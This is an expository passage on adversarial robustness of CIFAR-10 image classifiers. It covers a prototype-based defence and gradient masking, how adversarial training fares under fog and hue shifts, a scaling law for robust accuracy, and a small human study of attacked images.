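Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to improve existing robust networks by replacing only their last step. His module compares an image's representation with a typical representation of each class and picks the nearest, much as radial basis function units compare an input with a template. He reports that this made several leading networks more robust after a little fine-tuning. But the module contains a discontinuous step that hides the gradient, so testing it with standard attacks overestimates its robustness. Wang therefore also attacked it through several substitute networks. Similar defences have later failed against better attacks, so the gain needs independent testing.

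Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of change to an image, and it can make the network less accurate under others. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, however, adversarial training improves accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a result for another change too large for a small epsilon to cover: shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images lowered a convolutional network's accuracy to below 10%.

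### How far more data and computation can go

The record network trained on 500 million samples, including about 300 million different synthetic images. CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes. With the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The whole run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

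Bartoldson and colleagues chose the network's size and the amount of data with a scaling law. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss to

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. They let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The fit indicated that earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data they had. With the same computation as the 2023 record, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59%, almost a point higher.

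The same law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data as good as real photographs. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates to about a billion times the computation used for the record network, so it depends heavily on the formula holding far outside the range of the experiments. A second formula gave a similar limit, but both assume that some loss can never be removed.

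Three members of the team classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, to find out where such a limit could come from. They were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

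The team judged 727 of the images to be invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most participants made the same wrong choice as the network. An ε of 8/255 is therefore large enough to change what some of these small images show, at least when the attacker computes the perturbation on a robust network.

Three participants from the research team are too few to measure the human limit precisely, and nobody computed perturbations designed to fool them. Even so, invalid images explain only a small part of the network's errors. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.
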